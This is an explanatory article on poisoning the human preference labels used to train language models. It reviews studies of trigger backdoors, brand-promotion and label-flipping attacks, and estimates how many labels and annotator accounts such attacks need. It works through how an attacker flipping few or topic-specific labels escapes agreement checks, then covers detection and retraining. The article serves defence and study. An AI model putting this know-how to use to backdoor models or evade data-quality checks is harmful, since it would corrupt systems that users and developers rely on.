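The first ten flips hardly change what users see, but the four between 13 and 17 nearly reverse it. A lone saboteur's label could make no visible difference and still bring the model closer to the point where a few more flips would. Actual training usually stops well short of the full solution, so the change would probably be more gradual. At β = 1 the last two columns would be identical, which is the case described in Wojtowicz and colleagues' lottery result.

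Rating sites also have thresholds. A product's average changes gradually, but on a page that sorts products by score, an extra 0.01 stars can move it above a rival.

### Spread in neural networks

Neural networks learn their own features, so it is harder to predict which responses a label will affect. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that similarity matters there too. In their attacks, flipping the labels of pairs that resembled the target often worked as well as methods that estimated each flip's effect from the curvature, and sometimes much better.

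Other evidence comes from a model that nobody attacked. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found that OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused during its DPO training. When the researchers removed the preference pairs that their method identified as responsible and retrained the model, the harmful behaviour fell by 63%. When they swapped the labels on those pairs instead, it fell by 78%. Swapping probably had a larger effect because it reverses a pair's influence instead of only removing it.

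In another case, Goodfire found that DPO had taught a model to offer many more web links, especially when people asked for resources on sensitive topics. Almost all the links were invented, so the model can't have been copying particular links that the labels rewarded. It had learned a general habit from responses that looked helpful. By contrast, a false rating of one hotel doesn't change another hotel's score, at least on a site that only calculates averages.

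The effect of a poisoned label can also be limited to similar prompts. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while annotators in two research datasets disliked them. A model with a single weight for jokes would have to average these preferences, but a neural network can learn that jokes suit some kinds of prompt and not others. A poisoned label about a joke in a Reddit-style conversation might then have little effect on the model's legal advice.

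These cases involve sets of labels, so they show that labels' effects spread but don't measure how much a single label contributes.

### One annotator who exaggerates

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single annotator who misreports their preferences can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. This seems to contradict the idea that each label has only its fair share of influence. The proof concerns a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each annotator's preferences separately and then searches for the behaviour with the highest combined value to all of them.

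An example with 11 annotators and two responses illustrates the proof. Ten annotators prefer A by a margin of about 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula each picks it about 73% of the time. The eleventh prefers B by only 0.01, but pretends to care intensely about a feature of B that nobody cares about, and picks B virtually every time, as someone with a margin of 10 would. The apparent preferences add up to slightly more for B than for A, so the method chooses B. B is worth 0.01 to the group, while A would have been worth about 10.

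The attack works because the method treats consistent labels as a sign of strong preference. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that every annotator supplies unlimited labels covering every possible behaviour. It also allows one annotator to claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined.

The trick fails with a standard reward model, which pools the labels regardless of who gave them. If all 11 annotators labelled this pair equally often, honest labels would favour A 71% of the time. The eleventh annotator's lie would reduce that to 66%, and A would still win. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in the limit where annotators always pick the response they prefer, pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. An annotator can then reverse a choice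 but cannot exaggerate its strength.

So the theorem identifies a risk in newer methods that model each annotator separately, often to treat minorities fairly, but it isn't evidence that one annotator can overturn an ordinary reward model. A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to lie about one's preferences, but it wouldn't stop a saboteur who really wants the model to give bad answers, because that person's honest preferences would still count.

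Making a method strategyproof can also make the resulting model worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model in the worst case, where k is the number of annotators. They propose a compromise that takes the median of the annotators' estimated weights for each feature. An annotator who claims a weight of 10 instead of 1 then usually doesn't change the median. A small incentive to lie remains because the method estimates the weights from a limited number of labels. Quadrupling the labels per annotator roughly halves the bound on that incentive. The guarantee also requires that the model can adjust each feature independently.

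Averaging ratings creates the same incentive to exaggerate. A guest may think that the hotel with 50 ratings and an average of 4.2 deserves a 4.0. Giving it one star would lower the average by 0.06, while giving it an honest four stars would lower it by less than 0.01. The five-star scale limits how much the guest can exaggerate, much as pooling limits an annotator to one choice per label.

### Ratings that spread

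Besides displaying average ratings, many shops feed ratings into recommendation systems, which predict what each customer will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Posting false ratings to change these predictions is called a shilling attack. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research on an attacker who adds a limited number of fake users to get certain products into the top recommendations of as many real users as possible.

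Suppose a shop predicts how much a customer will like a tent by averaging the ratings of the ten most similar people who have reviewed it. If those ten are honest and gave it an average of 3.5 stars, the prediction is 3.5. If two fake accounts that gave five stars replace two typical reviewers, the prediction rises to 3.8. It doesn't change for customers whose ten most similar reviewers are all genuine. How widely the false ratings affect predictions therefore depends on which customers the fake accounts resemble, just as how widely a flipped label affects a reward model depends on which other pairs resemble the flipped one. Systems that learn a shared set of numbers for users and products are even more like a reward model, because a false rating of one tent can also change predictions for other products.

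People can also spread a false rating. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly altered comment ratings on a large news-aggregation site over five months, covering 101,281 comments. According to MIT News, a comment with an artificially raised rating was 32% more likely to get a favourable vote from the next person who saw it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, better writing can't explain the difference. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, summarised the result as evidence that earlier ratings affect later ones, so the outcome depends on the order of votes.

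Artificial negative votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further negative votes, but more people voted to correct them. The upward effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news.

Herding of this kind can stop honest ratings from diluting false ones. After ten false ratings have raised a product's mean from 3.8 to 3.91, another 100 honest buyers who still give 3.8 on average will reduce the effect from 0.11 stars to 0.06. If the higher score leads those buyers to give 0.1 stars more than they otherwise would, the effect stays at about 0.10. However, buyers may be harder to sway than readers of free comments. *Culling the herd* (2016), which used randomised experiments in video on demand, tentatively suggests that ratings may resist herding where customers can learn about a product's quality elsewhere.

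Annotators who label the same item independently can't be influenced by one another's answers, because they don't see them. But a confident, dishonest judgment might sway contractors who review other people's work.

The model itself could produce a similar effect, provided that the developer trained a new one between batches and kept using the earlier data. The developer's current model generates the responses, so if poisoned labels had trained it to stop recommending the medicine, few pairs in the next batch would include a recommendation for honest annotators to prefer. The poisoned labels would then keep most of their influence.

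## How many poisoned labels it takes

Flipping one label changes a reward model's scores for every response that shares features with the labelled pair, though usually by very little. No experiment appears to have shown that a single poisoned label can generalise into a new behaviour, though people who worry about annotation sometimes suggest that it may. The smallest sets of poisoned labels that clearly changed a language model's behaviour contained a few hundred labels, all pushing in the same direction, and many attacks needed thousands.

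### A backdoor in Anthropic's data

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr ran the experiment that most later studies build on. They took about 42,500 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic published in 2022, in which annotators tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and then picked the less harmful of two responses. In a random share of these comparisons, they added a secret trigger to the prompt and swapped the two responses, so that the more harmful one was labeled as preferred. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the altered data.

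They measured accuracy by how often a reward model gave the higher score to the response the annotator had really chosen. With clean data, accuracy was about 75% on test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. After the researchers poisoned 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell to about 44%. The test prompts were new, so the reward models had learned a general rule from those 212 examples. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 75%, even with 10% of the data poisoned.

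At 44% accuracy, the reward models favoured the harmful response in 56% of pairs, which is still close to chance. They had mostly lost their preference for harmless responses. When 5% of the data was poisoned, they favoured the harmful response in more than 70% of pairs, and by wider margins.

The attack became much harder when the researchers trained a chatbot with these reward models. To make the chatbot comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, they had to poison about 5% of the comparisons. This came to more than 2,100 labels, ten times as many as it took to confuse the reward model. An attacker who poisoned only prompts about one topic, such as murder, needed 3%, but the backdoor then worked mostly on that topic. Rando and Tramèr called RLHF surprisingly robust and thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

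### Why reinforcement learning weakens the attack

While the reward model is being trained, the attacker supplies both the trigger and the label. During reinforcement learning, the attacker contributes only the prompts, and only if the developer reuses them. The main model generates the responses, so a poisoned reward model can reinforce a harmful response only if the main model happens to produce one.

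Suppose the main model responds harmfully to one in ten prompts that contain the trigger, a figure chosen only for illustration. With 0.5% poisoning, 212 of the 42,500 prompts contain the trigger, so the harmful behaviour earns a reward about 21 times in one pass through the prompts. Harmless responses keep earning rewards on the other 42,300 prompts. With 5% poisoning, the harmful behaviour earns a reward about 213 times, and each reward is larger because the reward model is more confident. In both cases, the penalty on drift holds the main model close to its earlier behaviour.

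Developers don't always reuse the prompts, and OpenAI didn't for InstructGPT. If the prompt sets are separate, the trigger might never appear during this stage of the main model's training, and the backdoor would then get no direct reinforcement.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, found some support for this explanation. Their attacker wanted a model to praise or criticise one of six targets, including Coca-Cola and refugees, and used no trigger. Unlike someone who only labels, this attacker could insert whole comparisons, with responses that another AI model had written to mention the target. The 3,500 pairs inserted into one dataset made up 1% of it, and the 2,000 inserted into another made up 4.6%. In each round of training, the main model generated 32 responses to every prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

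After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trend was rising and at least 10% of responses mentioned the target in the intended tone. In ten of the 12 attempts to plant praise, at least 95% of responses mentioned the target favorably. Criticism was harder to plant. Attacks always succeeded when the model mentioned the target in the intended tone in more than 5.3% of its responses before reinforcement learning began. An attacker who could poison only the reward model would therefore probably need a target that the model already mentioned fairly often.

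### Attacks on DPO

DPO doesn't depend on the main model stumbling on the right behaviour, because each label acts on the main model directly. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, repeated the backdoor attack on the same Anthropic data, and compared poisoning random pairs with poisoning carefully chosen ones. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's responses from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data:

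| Pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 43) | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% (about 210) | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% (about 430) | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% (about 2,100) | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 210 chosen pairs did as much damage as 1,700 random ones. With 43 pairs, choosing them made no difference. (The fall from 3.43 to 2.93 in the random column suggests that the ratings are fairly noisy.)

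The researchers chose the pairs by training a model on the whole clean dataset and taking those on which it most strongly favoured the annotator's choice. An annotator can't do this, and rehearsing on a different model would not help much, since the best pairs depend on the model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% of their top 0.5% in common, while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. The random column is therefore the better guide to what an annotator could achieve. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, credits earlier attacks by Wu and colleagues with manipulating models by flipping even fewer labels, 0.3%, but the same caution applies because those attacks also picked their labels from the full dataset.

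Sanderson and colleagues got stronger results with random pairs in June 2026, again on Anthropic's data. Poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons, or roughly 640, made a 1.7-billion-parameter model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. With 2%, it complied with all of them. But when they poisoned a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, even 5%, the share that had worked for Rando and Tramèr, had almost no effect on its own.

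The choice of trigger may partly explain the conflict. Rando and Tramèr mostly used a conspicuous word, while Sanderson and colleagues used an ordinary sentence. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested several triggers in DPO attacks meant to make models mention a particular company. With 3% of the data poisoned, using an ordinary question as the trigger raised the share of Llama 3 8B's responses that mentioned the company by 5.6 percentage points over a clean model. Using a word that looked out of place raised it by 96.6 points.

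Across the 21 models in PoisonBench, poisoning increased mentions of four brands and political subjects by an average of less than one to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 family and less vulnerable in the Yi 1.5 family. These attacks rewrote the preferred responses to include the brand or subject, which an annotator who only labels responses couldn't do. Another set of attacks added a trigger and swapped the labels on 5% of a different dataset, or 3,098 pairs. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21% to 58%, depending on the model, but honesty scores never fell by more than 12%.

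Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5%, and concluded that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model. Their own formulas suggest otherwise. For Llama 3 8B and one company, the best fit was:

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

Here f is the share of responses that mention the company when the trigger is present, and r is the share of pairs that the attacker poisoned. The formula gives an f of 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% when r is 0.1%, 0.25% when r is 1%, 4.5% when r is 3%, and 79% when r is 5%. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies f by about four.

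Once there were enough poisoned labels, their effect generalised. In one test, the researchers put a year in every prompt and poisoned only pairs dated 2024 or 2025, which made up 3% of the data. The trained models were also less helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared in training, but they behaved normally for 2020 and 2021.

### Preferences that models learn but don't act on

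A model can fit poisoned labels without changing its answers much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used DPO to teach two models to speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. They poisoned 10% of the training pairs. After training, Pythia 2.8B assigned a higher probability to the negative response than to the neutral one in 98.7% of those pairs, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 99.6%. But on new prompts about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to only 30% for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

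The researchers suggest that this happens because DPO trains only the relative preference between two responses. In the earlier DPO example, training raised the log-probability of response A by 3 and lowered that of B by 5, for a gap of 8. Lowering A by 2 and B by 10 would give the same gap and the same loss, but the model would become less likely to write A. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so another run might give rather different percentages. Still, 10% is five times the share that gave Sanderson and colleagues complete success, and a backdoor that makes a model comply with requests may be easier to plant than an opinion.

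Clean labels can also suppress a backdoor that is already in the model. Before preference training, developers usually have a model imitate example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught their models to refuse harmful requests, the resulting backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. After DPO or reinforcement learning on clean preference data, its success rate fell almost to zero.

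Poisoned labels could revive the dormant backdoor, though. When the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs, the backdoor worked every time. This combined attack took about 23 examples and 425 labels, or 448 items in all. That is 30% fewer than the roughly 640 labels in the attack on DPO alone, which poisoned 1.5% of the preference pairs and worked 92.8% of the time. The researchers describe the two budgets as equal, but their percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. With reinforcement learning, the combination worked on the larger models even though neither part had worked alone.

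Annotation vendors sell both preference labels and the kind of expert-written golden outputs that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. An attacker with accounts on both kinds of project might therefore need fewer labels than the studies of preference data alone suggest.

### Getting the same effect from fewer flips

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* examines how few flips could replace an existing attack. The method works because, when a reward model's features are fixed, only the sum of the flips' pushes on the weights matters. Suppose flipping one label pushes the weights by d₁ and flipping another pushes them by d₂. If the feature differences in a third pair equal d₁ + d₂, flipping that pair's label alone has the same effect as flipping the other two. Such substitutes are common when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features.

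The researchers applied this method to an attack that makes answers longer by flipping 5% of the labels. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, they needed 8% to 13% fewer flips, and the average effect was about the same. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, they needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, but the effect was weaker. Llama 2 7B's answers, for example, became 87% longer instead of 108%. The method did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which had fewer comparisons than features. Even with the largest reduction, an attacker would still have to flip about 5,600 of the 160,800 labels.

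### Whether the number or the share matters

All these results come from datasets of a particular size, and it isn't clear how they would scale. If 2,100 poisoned labels succeed because they are 5% of the data, a developer can protect a model by collecting more honest labels, but this doesn't help if an attack only needs a fixed number. On a project with a million labels from 10,000 annotators who each supplied 100, an attacker would need 500 accounts to provide 5% of the labels but only 21 to provide 2,100. At $70 an account, 500 accounts would cost $35,000 and 21 would cost $1,470.

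In pretraining on vast amounts of web text, there is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters most. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes an experiment with 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that made a model write gibberish when a trigger appeared in its prompt. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

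The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors in how AI agents call software tools, reports 161 fine-tuning runs that varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, regardless of their share of the data.

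The number needed can be nearly constant for one kind of backdoor and several times higher for another. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 2,500 poisoned documents had almost no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters. After the later stages of training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even when the model had 32 attempts at each. Raising the number to 50,000 didn't make the attack more effective. It is probably harder to make a model take a particular action after several more rounds of training than to make it write gibberish straight after pretraining.

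Nobody appears to have run this test on preference labels, holding the number of poisoned labels fixed while adding more honest ones. The closest is a single comparison by Rando and Tramèr. They poisoned 3% of the data, or about 1,280 prompts, and ran two passes of reinforcement learning over the prompts. The main model was trained on poisoned prompts about 2,550 times, compared with about 2,130 times in a single pass at 5%. The backdoor worked but was weaker than at 5%, which the researchers took as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. However, training twice on the same 1,280 prompts isn't equivalent to training once on 2,550 different ones.

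Whether the number or the share of poisoned labels matters more may depend on the attacker's goal. If only the attackers use a certain trigger, honest labels do almost nothing to correct what the reward model learns about it, however many there are. The number should therefore matter most for the reward model, and perhaps for DPO. In reinforcement learning, adding clean prompts makes the trigger rarer and gives the main model more training on good behavior, so the share could matter again. The share should matter even more for an attack without a trigger, such as one that makes answers longer, because honest annotators who prefer short answers counteract it.

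### How much random error training tolerates

Careless annotators also produce wrong labels, and developers train useful models on their work. Suppose annotators flip a share e of all labels by accident. A response that people would otherwise prefer with probability p then wins with probability:

e + (1 − 2e)p

If annotators prefer a response 80% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped at random, the response still wins 68% of the time. Its margin in the reward model shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 but stays positive. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, random errors weaken the preferences in the data without reversing any of them. The developer can compensate by collecting roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, where e is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many for an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times for 20% and 25 times for 40%. This assumes that errors are equally likely on every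 pair.

Ordinary preference data already contains a lot of disagreement. Rando and Tramèr's reward models trained on unpoisoned data matched the annotator's choice in only about 75% of test pairs, which was a very good result for that dataset. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists small amounts of poison partly because it already has to cope with so much disagreement.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried attacks without a trigger. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen with the help of a clean model, did about as much damage as flipping 50% at random, which leaves the labels with no information about what people prefer. The 5% attack in *RLHFPoison* needed far fewer labels because it aimed only to make answers longer.

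Coordinated wrong labels are dangerous because they agree with one another. If careless annotators scattered 212 errors over Anthropic's comparisons, about one label in 200 would be wrong on every topic, and the honest labels would easily outweigh the errors. When Rando and Tramèr attached the same number of wrong labels to one trigger, nothing in the data contradicted them. This may also be why a version of DPO designed for noisy labels gave almost no protection in PoisonBench. Averaged over two attacks, it reduced the damage only from 30.0% to 28.6%.

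### Safeguards missing from the experiments

In all these studies, the researchers added the poisoned labels directly to the data, so nobody had to pass a vendor's vetting or submit 2,100 bad labels without making a reviewer suspicious. Rando and Tramèr state that they assume no quality checks. A developer who discarded the early batches from a new vendor, or dropped annotators who often disagreed with gold answers, would remove some of the poisoned labels before training. The experiments therefore measure how many poisoned labels have to reach the model, and an attacker would have to submit more.

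Overlap would make an even bigger difference to backdoors. Suppose attackers make up 5% of the annotators and write prompts that contain a trigger, but the software gives each prompt to three random annotators and keeps the majority's choice. On clear-cut pairs, the attackers would win about 0.7% of the votes on their own prompts. The other 99.3% would train the reward model to prefer the harmless response when the trigger is present, the opposite of what the attackers wanted. Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which many of these experiments use, had a single annotator for each comparison.

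Other conditions that the experiments left out could favour the attacker. The largest model in these preference experiments had 14 billion parameters, and PoisonBench gives no reason to think that size alone protects the much bigger models that companies sell. Most of the experiments also poisoned only one stage of training, but a company may buy its example responses and its preference labels from the same vendor, where an attacker could poison both.

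## Finding and removing false ratings and labels

Anyone can search for false ratings, because they are public. Only vendors and developers can search for poisoned labels, but they have better evidence, including who made each label and how often that person agreed with colleagues. They can use this evidence to quickly catch an annotator who always lies, but it is of little use against one who lies occasionally or on one topic. False ratings are easier to remove than poisoned labels, because deleting a label doesn't change a model already trained on it.

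### Who can look

He and colleagues studied Amazon's false reviews from outside the company. They saved reviews of the products they were studying as the reviews appeared, then checked which ones remained to see what Amazon had deleted. They also trained a text classifier on one-star reviews. It was right 63% to 75% of the time about whether the product's seller had recruited false reviewers, compared with 50% for guessing. A rival seller or a journalist could do similar work.

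Sellers know that Amazon is also looking for fake reviews. Those recruiting reviewers on Facebook told them to search for the product, because a direct link might give them away, and accepted only Americans with a history of good reviews. Since these reviewers really bought the product, Amazon's "verified purchase" badge didn't help distinguish their reviews from real ones. It appeared on 97% of the reviews that Amazon deleted and 96% of reviews overall. Amazon said it spent more than $500 million fighting fraud and abuse in 2019 and employed over 8,000 people to do it.

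Outsiders can't look for false labels unless a developer publishes the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' working conditions may systematically bias their labels, and proposes a framework for auditing this. But an auditor would need the companies that hold the labels to cooperate.

Some methods of catching review fraud also work for annotation. A vendor can search its payment and device records for linked accounts, but it sees only its own accounts, so it can't link an attacker's account to one at a competitor. Coordinated timing is a weaker clue in annotation than on a rating site, where a sudden burst of five-star ratings looks odd. Annotators all start work when a batch arrives, so honest labels come in bursts too. A vendor could still look for accounts that are never active at the same time, which might mean one person is running them in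 turn.

Other methods of detecting false ratings rely on data that preference annotation often lacks. Rating sites can look for groups of accounts that keep reviewing the same products, but when software assigns items at random, two annotators label the same ones only by chance. Text analysis can't be used on labels that come without written comments. Researchers have also compared hotels' ratings on Expedia and TripAdvisor to find signs of manipulation, but a private set of labels seldom has a second set to compare it with.

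Vendors and developers can instead check labels against gold answers and other annotators' labels for the same items. Routine checks can remove a lot of data even when nobody is attacking a study. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, discarded 151 of its 972 main judgments because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

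### How honest disagreement hides an attacker

Suppose two honest annotators agree on a share a of the items they both label, and an attacker flips a random share s of their own labels. On the labels the attacker leaves alone, they agree with an honest colleague at the usual rate, a. On the flipped ones, every agreement becomes a disagreement and vice versa, so the rate is 1 − a. Overall:

attacker's agreement rate = (1 − s)a + s(1 − a) = a − s(2a − 1)

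If a is 0.73 and the attacker flips 5% of labels, the rate falls by 0.05 × 0.46, or 2.3 percentage points. The standard error of an agreement rate, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(a(1 − a)/n) for n items. With 100 overlapping items it is 4.4 points, so the vendor would see nothing unusual. For the fall to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for suspicion, the vendor needs:

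n = 4a(1 − a) / (s(2a − 1))²

That comes to about 1,500 items. An attacker who flips 20% of labels reaches the threshold after 93 items. One who flips every label agrees with colleagues only 27% of the time, and a handful of items is usually enough to detect this. On ten items, about 73% of such attackers would match their colleagues three times or fewer, compared with less than 1% of honest annotators.

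Annotators typically agree with each other 73% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study, the rate was 72%. For InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% among the annotators who supplied the training data, and 77.3% in a second group that hadn't taken the screening test. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80%, and describes 60% to 75% as more usual. Agreement also depends on the question. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found 70% agreement on which response was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people comparing the persuasiveness of arguments agreed only 56% of the time.

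The last column of the table applies the formula to an attacker who flips 5% of labels.

| Source | Judgment | Agreement rate | Overlapping items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness | 56% | 27,000 |
| *RMB* | Helpfulness | 70% | 2,100 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Quality of summaries | 72% | 1,700 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Overall preference | 72.6% | 1,600 |
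| *RMB* | Harmlessness | 86% | 370 |

In the summarisation study, only 10% to 20% of each annotator's items came from a pool that others also labelled. At that rate, one person would have to label 7,500 to 15,000 items to produce 1,500 that overlap. At three minutes each, that would take at least 375 hours, or more than 60 hours a week on a typical six-week contract.

Even that much overlap may not be enough, because honest annotators differ from one another. In the summarisation study, annotators' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. An attacker who agrees 70.7% of the time is well within that range, and more data would make the estimate of their rate more precise without showing that they are an attacker.

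Suppose, though, that all honest annotators had the same underlying rate. On a project with 10,000 annotators, 100 of them attackers, a threshold of two standard errors would catch about 50 attackers and wrongly flag about 225 honest people. A vendor can dismiss everyone flagged, but it may lose useful labels. Leaving out annotators with low agreement didn't improve the reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

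A vendor could ask a suspect to label the same items again, but honest people don't always give the same answers. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75, or 68%. When their original preference was slight, they chose the same response in 17 of 29. Those questions were partly about personal taste, so people might be more consistent when judging which of two summaries is accurate.

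The checks still make an attack more expensive, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to label honestly most of the time. In the earlier example of a million labels from 10,000 annotators, 21 accounts that flipped every label could supply 2,100 poisoned labels for $1,470. With 10 to 20 shared items each, those accounts would probably stand out. If each account flipped only 5% of its labels, the attacker would need 420 accounts, costing $29,400, for the same 2,100 poisoned labels.

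### Better test items

Items with clear-cut answers make a much better test. If honest annotators match the gold answer 95% of the time, flipping 5% of labels lowers that rate by 4.5 points, and 94 test items are enough for the drop to equal two standard errors. But the attacker can avoid detection by answering honestly whenever the answer is obvious.

One solution is to use test items that look like ordinary work. *Users as Annotators* (2025) takes the two responses in each pair from different models, one known to be better than the other, and judges people by how often they prefer the better model's response. No single pair has a known answer, so an attacker has nothing to recognise. The formula above still works if a is the rate at which honest people prefer the better model's response. The summarisation study similarly mixed in comparisons between a model's summaries and human-written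 ones to check whether its annotators' standards changed over time.

None of this helps much if the attacker flips labels on just one topic. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 items and flips only the 20 labels about the medicine from earlier sections. Their overall agreement rate would fall by 0.9 points, and the vendor would need about 9,300 overlapping items to notice, more than nine times as many as the annotator has labelled. Their agreement rate on the medicine alone would be about 27%, but if 10% to 20% of items overlap, only two to four of the 20 would have a second label. The vendor would also have to know which topic to check. If it tested every annotator on 500 topics, with a test that honest people fail 2% of the time, each honest annotator would fail about ten tests.

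Tests of the reward model can miss the problem for the same reason. In *SAFER*, researchers flipped a small number of labels on the pairs that did most to teach safe behaviour. The reward model's safety score fell substantially, but its score on ordinary chat hardly changed, so a developer that tested only chat would have missed the attack.

### Tracing bad behaviour back to labels

A developer can look for labels that make the reward model worse instead of comparing annotators with each other. Min and colleagues did this with influence functions. The developer collects a small validation set of pairs with labels it trusts. For each training label, the method estimates whether giving that label more weight would raise or lower the reward model's loss on the validation set. A label that would raise the loss is suspicious. This is the earlier calculation of a flipped label's effect on another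 pair, applied to the validation set instead.

To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. For the validation set they used 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response. The method ranked a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for most of the other detectors they tried. In a second experiment, where the flipped labels favoured flattery, it did so 71% of the time. Influence functions also did better than asking GPT-4o which response was more helpful.

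The method also found errors that nobody had planted. When people reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels in the original dataset, they judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, 13 were wrong. The method is therefore good at choosing which labels to review, but a developer that deleted everything it flagged would lose many correct labels.

Its main weakness against an attacker is that it depends on the choice of validation set. For the length experiment, the researchers picked pairs that would reveal a preference for long answers, and a general validation set worked less well. Fifty well-chosen pairs were enough, but using pairs from another dataset lowered the 80% to 62%. A developer therefore has to guess what the attacker wants. If a backdoor's trigger doesn't appear in the validation set, the poisoned labels may have almost no effect on the loss there, so the method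 would be unlikely to flag them.

Preparing 100,000 labels took 11.1 hours, but the influence calculation then took only 92 seconds, so a developer could at least test many guesses quickly, using a separate validation set for each sensitive topic. Adding up the scores of all the labels from one annotator might also reveal a pattern too weak to see in any single label, but Min and colleagues didn't test this. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also found influence functions promising for filtering noisy preference data, but the amount of computation required limited it to one small dataset.

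Detectors that look only for odd scores can fail almost completely. Duan and colleagues tried to detect their own poisoned image pairs using a reward model's scores. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the better of two detectors caught 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with the 5% that random flagging at the same rate would have caught.

### Deleting a rating and retraining a model

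Suppose the site discovers that the five one-star ratings that lowered the hotel's average from 4.2 to 3.91 were false. Removing them reduces the total from 215 stars to 210 and the count from 55 ratings to 50, which returns the average to exactly 4.2.

Removing false ratings doesn't undo the effects they have already had. In He and colleagues' data, Amazon took a median of 53 days to delete a review, while most of the recruiting campaigns lasted less than a month. The products had moved up in Amazon's search results by then, and they kept most of that gain for at least two months after recruiting stopped. Honest customers influenced by the false ratings may also have left their own ratings, which Amazon has no reason to delete.

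The most reliable remedy for a poisoned label is to retrain the model without it. The developer can skip the most expensive stage, pretraining, if it kept a copy of the model from before preference training. But it still has to retrain the reward model, repeat the reinforcement learning and any later stages, and test the result. If the poisoned model wrote the responses for later batches of comparisons, those batches may also need replacing. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies that other people downloaded.

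Retraining also works only if the developer has found enough of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data. Removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining did not get rid of the effects.

Something similar could happen with preference labels. If a developer found 80% of the roughly 2,100 poisoned labels behind Rando and Tramèr's chatbot backdoor, about 425 would remain. That is probably too few to backdoor the retrained chatbot, but twice the number that made the reward model's scores unreliable on prompts with the trigger.

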